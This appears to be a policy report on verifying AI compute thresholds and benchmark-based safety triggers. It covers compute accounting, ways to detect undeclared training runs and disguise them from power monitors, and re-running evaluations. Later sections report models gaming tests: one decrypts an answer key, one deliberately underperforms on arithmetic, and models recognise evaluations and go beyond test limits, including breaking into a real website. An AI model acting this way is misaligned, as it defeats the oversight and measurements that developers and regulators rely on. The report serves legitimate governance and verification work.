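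The hardware method captures the attempts, but it needs a different utilisation figure for reinforcement learning, and outsiders have little to base one on. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Applying the pre-training rate to the whole run could therefore overestimate the compute used for reinforcement learning several times over.

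Experts disagree about whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that AI models produce. The European Commission counts it if the data is not publicly accessible, and includes discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out any synthetic data that could also train other models, because generating it resembles collecting an ordinary dataset. They acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

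In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. The Commission does not count the computation that trained the teacher. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that this kind of exemption encourages developers to move computation into whatever the rules leave out. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million did not include training its teacher, R1. They would count everything a developer spends on a project, including versions it abandons. They would mainly exempt open resources that the developer gets free from others and work that only reduces risks to society.

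Repeated updates create another difficulty, because each training job can be small even when the total is large. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total for a model that starts from existing parameters includes the computation used to produce them. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then updates it three times, using 4 × 10^23 FLOP each time, the total reaches 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. A checker who saw only the records of the latest update would find less than a twentieth of that total.

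Some companies modify models that they did not train. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. To check that fraction, a regulator needs reliable compute figures for both the original model and the modification.

### Honest logs, three different answers

These disagreements can prevent a check from working even when nobody has falsified anything. Suppose a developer keeps perfect logs and shows them all to a regulator. The quantities below are invented and are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10.

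| Activity | Quantity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | Included | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | Included | Included | Included |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | 3.0 | Included | Left out | Included |
| Training a teacher model | 20.0 | Left out | Left out | Included |
| **Total** | | **10.6** | **7.6** | **30.6** |

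The regulator could confirm every line of the declaration and still not know whether the trigger had been met. A developer that left out the synthetic data would report 7.6 and send no notification, while the Commission would calculate 10.6. The Commission would base any enforcement on its own guidelines, but it says that these are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

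The Commission has the better argument on synthetic data because of the recital, but other cases are less clear. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best. The guidelines exclude computation that helped only through what people learned from it, and the developer could argue that this covers the four rejected versions. The Commission could answer that the developer needed all five to find the best one, just as it needed all 100 samples to find the best ten.

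If the regulator receives only a total, it may not notice the dispute. The figures 10.6 and 7.6 differ by a factor of 1.4, the average gap between the hardware and parameter methods, so the difference would look like ordinary measurement error. Hardware records would help little, because they show how much the chips were used but not for which activity. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total. This would reduce paperwork for a model far from the threshold, but for a model close to it, the compute from those activities could determine whether it crosses.

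Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor could check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. This would work under any definition of training compute. If the report also gives the size of each exempt item, a regulator can recalculate the total under its own rule. The regulator and developer would then be working from the same figures, even if they still disagreed about the law.

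### Estimates from public information

The public rarely has any of these records and relies largely on Epoch AI, whose database covered more than 3,700 models in November 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI scaling*). Epoch takes training compute figures from developers' publications where it can. Otherwise it estimates them with the same two methods a regulator would use, working from what is known about the model's design and data or about its chips and training time.

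According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a record labeled "Confident" should be accurate within a factor of 3, one labeled "Likely" within a factor of 10, and one labeled "Speculative" within a factor of 30, in either direction. Epoch has defined these labels by 90% confidence intervals since 2025 (Epoch AI, *Changelog*), so even if it judges its uncertainty perfectly, about one true value in ten will be outside the stated range.

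| Epoch's label | Range around an estimate of 10^26 FLOP | Lowest estimate that puts a model clearly above the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10^25 to 10^27 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 |

A model with a speculative estimate of 10^26 could therefore be below the EU threshold or 30 times above California's. For a declaration of 8 × 10^24, even a "Confident" estimate would be less precise than the regulator's twofold check. Public estimates are more useful for the very largest models. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, which has probably taken the leaders so far past 10^25 that a rough estimate is enough to show that they exceed it.

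Good data for estimating training compute are scarce for the models that matter most. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Partial disclosure can still leave a wide range of estimates. MiniMax revealed its total R&D compute spending, but Denain and Wu could only estimate that training Hailuo 02, one of its major models, probably cost between $5 million and $51 million.

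Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers have, and how much of it they use for research, for training and for serving users. These estimates give the public a rough upper limit on the compute a company could have used to train a model. Estimating the compute for a particular model also requires guessing the final training run's share of the company's R&D compute, which varied more than twofold among the three companies that Denain and Wu studied.

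Public estimates also tend to come late. Outsiders usually can't start estimating until a developer announces a model, whereas the AI Act's two-week notification deadline may pass before training has started.

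## Finding training runs that were never declared

A developer that wants to avoid a compute trigger can understate the size of a training run or not declare it. A bill or meter reading can disprove an understated figure, but an undeclared run has no figure to check. The regulator has to show that its list of runs is complete, which means accounting for every place where a large run could have happened.

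A compute trigger needs checks for both false totals and missing runs, because a dishonest developer will choose whichever form of cheating is safer. If a regulator would catch 90% of false totals but only 20% of missing runs, the developer would leave the run out, and improving the check on totals would make no difference. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this argument about treaties between rival states in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They distinguish undeclared work in data centres the checker knows about from work in data centres it doesn't know about, and the two need different methods.

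### Customers, clusters and chip sales

A secret run needs a lot of chips. To reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days, a developer would need about 3,300 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. Another company sold or rented out those chips, and a regulator can ask that company who has them.

Cloud companies could identify every customer that rents more than a set amount of computing power, much as banks identify account holders to prevent money laundering. Erben and colleagues suggest that the companies could also record who ultimately owns each customer and what it wants the chips for. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, included a basic version of this by requiring American cloud companies to identify and report foreign customers training highly capable models.

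The nearest American equivalent is now an export control. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Operators must find out who owns their customers to comply, so the rule should produce some of the information a regulator would want. But it is meant to control access to the chips, and it would not reveal an undeclared run by an American or European developer.

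Customer checks, like cloud billing records, miss a developer that owns its chips. They also miss a developer that splits its work between providers, unless a single authority adds up the reports.

A register of large clusters would cover privately owned chips too. Biden's order required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. That limit was far too high to identify every cluster capable of a training run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just under the limit could perform that many operations in about three days. To include every cluster that could do so within 90 days, the limit would have to be 30 times lower.

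In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so there are few places to start counting, and a chip stays on record wherever its owner installs it. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites, in which case even a site with 5,000 chips may need monitoring. With existing technology, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Tracing the chips already sold would be harder. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023.

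### Satellites and electricity

Satellite images can reveal an unregistered data centre and its cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are doing. Baker and colleagues treat the images as a supplement, because an owner can disguise a site or spread the work over many small ones. Electricity records are also limited, because the 3,300 chips in the earlier example would draw about 2.3 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Erben and colleagues consider this kind of surveillance most suitable as a last resort, against high-risk companies that a regulator suspects of persistent fraud.

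A power meter installed at a known data centre can help detect training runs. In a typical large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving users doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks the rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

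They then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of the recordings, but a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. No one has yet confirmed these rates at a real data centre, and other work with a similar cycle also sets off the alarm. The method is most useful at a site that is supposed only to serve users. If the developer openly trains models there, the regulator already expects to see the rhythm, so an extra run would be much harder to pick out.

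A sensor on a chip's own power supply gives a finer signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from a real GPU, the usual type of AI chip. A monitor trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. However, the monitor depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

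### Employees and finished models

Large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Anyone working on a run that their employer had hidden might report it, and so might staff at a cloud company or a chip supplier. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law, and SB 53 offers similar protection in California.

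Whistleblower protection helps only if employees realise something is missing. An engineer who worked on a model may not know whether the company declared it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular private interviews in which employees see the relevant parts of their company's declaration and say whether it matches what they know. If everyone attends, the employer can't tell who raised a concern. Baker and colleagues also suggest financial rewards, like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to.

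None of this requires new technology. How well it would work is hard to predict, because a company could limit knowledge of a run to a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues expect such teams to become easier to assemble as AI takes over more of the engineering.

A regulator can also estimate compute from a finished model's performance. The estimate is as rough as it is for declared runs, but it needs no access to the developer's records, so it could expose a powerful model from a company that had never declared anything. This method doesn't work if the company keeps the model for internal use, because outsiders can't test it.

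### Looking for unexplained chip-hours

Suppose the regulator knows where a developer's chips are. Compute accounting is a way to find out whether the developer used them for a run it didn't declare:

1. Count the chips and multiply by the hours they were available.
2. Collect a record of everything the developer says it ran, including experiments and services for users.
3. Work out how many chip-hours each item should have taken.
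4. Subtract these from the total and ask what the developer could have trained with the rest.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s for 90 days, which gives 21.6 million chip-hours, and declares one training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. These figures are invented, and for simplicity the regulator has already confirmed them. At that utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run should have taken about 5.6 million chip-hours.

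| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Serving users | 8.0 |
| Experiments | 4.6 |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.6 |
| Declared training run | 5.6 |
| Unexplained | 1.8 |
| **Total available** | **21.6** |

The unexplained hours would allow about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is too little to train a separate model above the EU threshold, which would take about 7 million chip-hours. But if the developer used those hours to train the declared model further, that model's total would be 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and the trigger should have fired.

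The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 50% instead of 40%, the declared run would have taken 4.5 million chip-hours. The unexplained part would grow to 2.9 million, enough for 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as before. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high utilisation, so that a developer can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than the regulator expects. But an honest developer with inefficient software would then have hours it couldn't explain, so they suggest helping such developers reach the assumed efficiency.

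Compute accounting also becomes less useful as companies grow, if the threshold stays the same. A developer with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and just over 3% of them would be enough for a separate run above 10^25 FLOP. To rule out such a run, the regulator would have to account for about 97% of the chip-hours.

Power readings could provide a second but weak estimate of the total. The energy each operation takes depends on conditions the operator controls, so the same reading fits many different amounts of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the reading could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they define capacity by the declared type of arithmetic, and hidden work might use a faster type.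 The 116% is a cautious upper limit, but they also found that an operator could actually hide at least 41%.

Under the strictest conditions considered, which included re-running the declared work, the upper limit fell to 5.9% of peak capacity. If H100s behaved the same way, that would still be about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the smaller developer. This limit would rule out a separate run above the EU threshold but not extra training of the declared model.

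### Signed chip records and partial re-running

In the example, the regulator trusted the developer's records of its other work. A dishonest developer could invent experiments to explain the missing hours, so compute accounting needs a way to test those records.

One approach is to have the chips produce the training records. With a feature called secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software. That software could record which code and data produced a model, then sign the record with a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. The signature would prove that the record was genuine. To reveal missing records, each chip could also keep a protected count of those it had signed. If the count was 500 and the developer handed over 499 records, the regulator would know that one was missing.

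Another hardware feature, Confidential Computing, might let the regulator learn a run's training compute without seeing the developer's model, data or code. It lets both sides agree on a program, run it on encrypted data and release only the result.

Parts of this exist. Nvidia and other chip designers have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and an open-source tool can produce a limited form of signed record. Nobody has built a system that guarantees a complete set of records. The security of current chips is also doubtful. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security features of this type. If a flaw is in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

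Partial re-running does not require trusting the developer's chips. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the integrity of training, the person training the model divides the run into short segments and saves the model's state at the start and end of each. They also record a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the saved files. The checker picks segments at random, re-runs each from its saved start and compares the result with the saved end. Small differences are normal, because chips don't always round numbers in the same way.

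If 10% of the segments were false, re-running 20 of them would expose at least one about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). If only one in 1,000 were false, the chance would be about 2%. Re-running is therefore good at exposing a largely invented run but poor at finding a small alteration. It can't reveal a run that the developer left off the list, but it makes it harder for the developer to fill the unexplained hours with invented work. A developer might still exaggerate how much computation its real work required, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence against records designed to pass the test.

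Secrecy is a bigger problem for re-running than for signed records, because the checker's computer needs the model, data and code. Scher and Thiergart propose using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, but call this "a tall order". Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a computation took place without revealing its contents, but *OVIG* (2026), which compares several ways of checking training, says they still take a lot of computation and are difficult to use for large models.

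The most developed 2026 prototype, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), combines a signed log with occasional re-running. Liu and Sharma designed it to make machine-learning research easier to trust, and tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It slowed training of the largest model by at most 19% and keeps the training method private. Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times larger than that model. The design also relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with a protected program on its own machines, which a regulator could not safely assume about a company with billions of dollars at stake.

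Another possibility is to record the data moving through a cluster and compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would do this, but it is only a design. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single recording point could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the device would have to sample the data or analyse it as it arrived.

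### What a regulator can establish today

Heim and Koessler describe training compute as externally verifiable, which today is true mainly of declared runs, and especially when an outside company keeps the billing records. To find undeclared runs, a regulator can use public reports of large chip purchases, customer records it can legally obtain, tips from employees and tests of released models. With these sources, it would be hard for an unknown company to train and sell a leading model unnoticed. But they can't rule out an extra, undeclared run by a well-known developer with 100,000 chips.

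That assurance would need a chip register that covers clusters as small as a few thousand chips, records that the developer cannot forge or withhold, and a secure place to re-run samples of the developer's work. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. The 2026 prototypes are progress, but they are still simulations, designs and small-scale tests.

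A regulator may not need all of it. Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart both set out to catch governments determined to hide what they are doing, and a company has less power than a government to silence its staff and suppliers. Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who could count chips, read job logs and interview engineers would make a large hidden run much riskier for a company, even without new hardware. The European Commission's obstacle is largely legal. Most data centres are outside Europe, so it would need other governments, above all the United States, to let its inspectors in or to share what their own inspectors find.

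## Re-running benchmark tests

A regulator checking a declared amount of training compute has to work from records, because nobody will train the model a second time. Repeating a benchmark takes much less compute. If a developer reports that its model solved 40% of a set of tasks, an outsider with the same model and tasks can rerun the test and see whether the result is close. The outsider doesn't have to trust the developer's records, although the developer usually still controls which model the outsider gets.

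### What a repeat needs

An outsider who wants to repeat a test needs:

- the same version of the model
- the same questions or tasks
- the code that scores the answers
- the same instructions, tools and token budget (how much text the model may read and write while it works)
- a version with its safeguards switched off, if the test measures a dangerous skill

Tests of a model under the same product name may use different versions of it. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference could be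 luck, since if two equally able models had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, their scores would differ by three or more over a third of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls that no earlier model had completed.

Companies sometimes change a model's version without announcing it. Brundage and colleagues report that companies may switch to a weaker or compressed model when their servers are overloaded, or update a model halfway through an outsider's test. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared API and chatbot scores for seven models from three companies, but could not verify that the two interfaces ran the same version of each model. Models with downloadable parameters avoid this problem, because a saved copy stays the same.

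The questions and scoring code can contain mistakes. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes running the official solutions to widely used coding benchmarks, all of which should pass. In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, 15 official solutions were invalid and another 9 ran out of time, so even a perfect model could lose marks. Mistakes can also raise scores. *Position* (2026) recounts how a mismatch between two parts of a testing program made it record every script failure as a success. An outsider who reuses the developer's scoring code will repeat such mistakes, but writing new code may introduce others. Reading the transcripts of individual attempts is slow but catches many of these problems.

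Small differences in settings also affect results. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that some servers cut off, without warning, the end of a prompt that is too long. The model then fails a question because it received only part of it.

Safeguards interfere most with tests run by members of the public, who can't switch them off. If a model refuses to write an exploit, a tester may not know whether it could have written one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on how often customers can query a model may leave too few results for a reliable score.

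| What the repeat needs | The public | An auditor with private access | A government institute such as AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model version | Released versions only, which may change without notice | Sometimes a version from before release | Sometimes a version from before release |
| Questions and scoring code | Those of public benchmarks | Its own, plus any the developer shares | Its own, plus any the developer shares |
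| Tools and token budget | Whatever the developer describes and the tester can afford | Depends on the agreement | Can set its own, often with a large budget |
| Safeguards off | No | Sometimes | Yes, in AISI's tests of OpenAI's models |

An auditor's access varies widely, and Charnock and colleagues describe three levels. At the lowest, the auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. At the highest, the auditor can inspect the model's internal calculations and train it further. Time is often short, even for a government institute. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

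An auditor with enough access to a developer's records can also recompute a reported figure without running the model, as METR did with Anthropic's capability index.

### Why a score is not an upper limit

If the outsider repeats the test and also gets 40%, this confirms that the model scores about 40% with that setup, but the model might still do better with another one. For a safety trigger, whether the model can do better usually matters more than the score itself, because a developer that reports a model as below a threshold is claiming that the model lacks some ability.

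The two claims differ because of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training used to bring out a model's best performance. A developer that wants a low score can get one without falsifying anything, by giving the model one attempt at each task, a small token budget and no tools. An outsider who copies this setup exactly will get the same low score.

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show how much the token budget can affect results. The model could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at The Last Ones, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Its progress had not levelled off at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The model's failure on Cooling Tower was also hard to interpret, because it got stuck on the office network and never properly reached the industrial controls.

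Running a test only a few times adds further uncertainty. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time (0.75^10), so ten failures are weak evidence that a model can't do something, even with that exact setup.

The result also depends on how the tester counts successes. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. Its average success rate over all attempts could be much lower. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.7^5). A threshold about what an attacker could achieve should probably allow for repeated attempts, since an attacker can usually try again.

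Outsiders can disprove a claimed upper limit with a single better result, but they can't prove it by failing to get one, however many times they try. The claim does become more believable if skilled testers with deep access and a large budget try hard to beat the reported score and fail. Repeating the test with the developer's own settings adds little, however careful the tester is.

### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

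Contamination means a model has seen the test's questions or answers before, usually in its training data. It raises scores, so on its own it would make a trigger fire too early. But a developer could blame contamination for a high score it would rather ignore, and outsiders can rarely search the training data to check that claim.

When a model may have memorised a test's answers, testers usually switch to new questions. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability. OpenAI also tested the model on software flaws that became public only after its knowledge cutoff, so it could not have memorised them in training. Such a test is hard to repeat fairly a year later, because newer models may have learned about the same flaws. Questions stay useful for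 longer if the tester keeps them secret, but then the public can't re-run the test.

A model with internet access may also find the answers while it works. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that this happened when it ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In nine cases the model came across leaked answers. In two others it guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answer key.

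Recognising a test can also lower a model's score if the model has a reason to do badly. Apollo Research demonstrated this in 2024 by giving models arithmetic questions. Some models first read a document saying that a high score would lead the developer to remove some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34% when it read the document. The situation was artificial, but it showed that a model could underperform deliberately without anyone training it to.

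Re-running the test doesn't solve this problem, because a model that recognises the developer's test will probably recognise the outsider's copy too. Charnock and colleagues suggest reading the model's written reasoning, which can help distinguish underperformance from a real limit. This works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. When Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

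### OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

Two disputes in 2025 show what public checks can find. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written for Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran the test itself and found that o3 solved about 10%.

Epoch used 290 problems, whereas OpenAI apparently used an earlier set of 180. With sets of those sizes, chance alone would typically separate two runs of the same model by about 3.5 percentage points, so it could not plausibly explain a gap of 15. Epoch suggested that the gap might be due to the different problems, or to OpenAI using better tools around the model or more computation per question.

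The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on visual puzzles, had tested the December version and reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model. The December version had scored 76% on the foundation's puzzles at the lower of two computation settings, while the released version scored 53% at its medium setting.

None of this shows that OpenAI's figure was false. The company had said in December that reaching 25% required aggressive use of computation, and its chart included a lower score close to Epoch's. But customers could reasonably have expected the product to match the 25% score.

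The case is more worrying when a benchmark score serves as a safety trigger. Suppose a safeguard had applied to any model that scored above 20%. The December version of o3 would have crossed that threshold, but an outsider who tested the released version would have concluded that o3 had not. The public re-run was accurate for the released model, but it would have given false reassurance about what OpenAI had built.

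Epoch, too, was only partly an outsider, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch held some problems back to test for contamination.

The second dispute concerned LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta stated in small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

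LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd. Because anyone could download that version, there was no doubt about which model LMArena was testing the second time. But outsiders could not run the experimental version themselves.

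*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tries many versions and publishes the best result can report a score that is accurate but partly due to luck. To judge that score, an outsider would need to know how many versions the company tried.

### The UK's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

A government institute can do much more than the public. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) described how the two models performed on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which is a simulated company network for testing hacking ability. The designers left a weak path for the models to find in AISI's earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, which also had stronger security.

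Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
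| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Both Astra models worked without human help. They formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

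AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level if it exploits unknown flaws in real systems, or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is good evidence that both models can do the latter, though it is a single simulated network with no active defenders.

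It provides less evidence about unknown flaws in real systems. Irregular's FrontierCyber test comes closer to measuring how well models find those, because it uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

OpenAI had already rated both models Critical, so AISI's tests confirmed the company's own rating. If OpenAI had instead rated GPT-6.2 Astra well below Critical, the same test could have exposed the false rating, because 12 successes in 12 runs would have been very hard to reconcile with it. AISI ran the tests from November 10 to 13, before the model's release, so it would have known in time to object. The public would have learned of the discrepancy about two weeks after the launch.

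A denial that GPT-5.6 Sol has a capability would be harder to test. Sol failed every attempt, which is consistent with OpenAI's lower rating, but it might have succeeded with a larger budget or better tools.

AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than it intended, so the models might have done worse with the intended access. If Sol had the same advantage, its failures suggest that the error did not make the range easy. Re-running the models on the same range would not have revealed the error.

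In August, OpenAI (2026) reported two more mistakes by outside testers. In one, AISI gave models internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them clearly what they could do with it. AISI found 19 cases in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other, Irregular ran tests that should have had no internet access, but a configuration error allowed it. A model broke into a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target.

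Such errors can distort scores, since a model with unexpected internet access may find tools or answers that the tester did not mean to provide. They can also make developers more cautious. OpenAI responded by reviewing how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, which tests of a model's full hacking ability often need.

### Unreleased models and proof of which model answered

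Outsiders can't repeat a test on a model they can't use. This is a serious gap for triggers that apply during development, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold. The public has to wait until the company releases the model, which it may never do, because it can keep the model for its own research. Auditors and institutes may get an earlier version, but the developer can continue training it after they finish testing.

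Short testing periods favour organisations that have prepared in advance. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median time would take more than a week if done one after another, so AISI presumably ran several at once to finish in four days. It also had the range ready. An auditor who began designing a comparable test when the model arrived would still have been working on it months after the release.

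Cryptography could help with one part of the problem, which is proving that two tests used the same model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype for this purpose. Anthropic had earlier promised to build one, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The method has two steps:

1. The company commits to a model by issuing a short code that it can't later match to a different set of parameters.
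2. For each answer, it produces a mathematical proof that the committed model generated it.

FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a type of proof that is short and can keep the parameters secret. A developer could publish the code for an unreleased model along with its test scores. When the model went on sale, customers could ask for proof that they were using the same one. This would have revealed immediately that the tested and released versions of o3 and Llama 4 were different, without anyone having to compare scores.

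The main obstacle is cost. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. If that applied to the whole bill, a $168 run of Zero Energy would cost roughly $12,000 to $16,000, which is affordable for an occasional test but far too expensive for everyday use. The overhead is still much lower than for earlier proofs, which *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. A tester could reduce the cost by asking for proofs of only a few answers, chosen at random after the model had given them all.

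A signed record from the chip that ran the model would be cheaper, but the tester would have to trust the chip's security.

Neither method would tell an outsider whether the developer had committed its strongest model, since a company could have a weak version tested and keep a better one for itself. A proof also wouldn't show that the model had suitable tools or enough tokens, or that it was using its full ability. Provable inference makes it easier to confirm that a particular model produced a score, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the highest score the developer could achieve.

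### What developers promise outside testers

In their safety frameworks, developers promise outsiders little chance to repeat their tests. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on whether outside organisations would replicate the company's tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, followed by OpenAI at 25%, but both left the outside work to their own discretion. No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders review or help design the tests, a stage at which they could object to weak elicitation.

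These scores are for frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic has since revised its policy. The company now guarantees outside review in some cases, but this review covers heavily redacted risk reports, and reviewing a report is different from re-running the tests.

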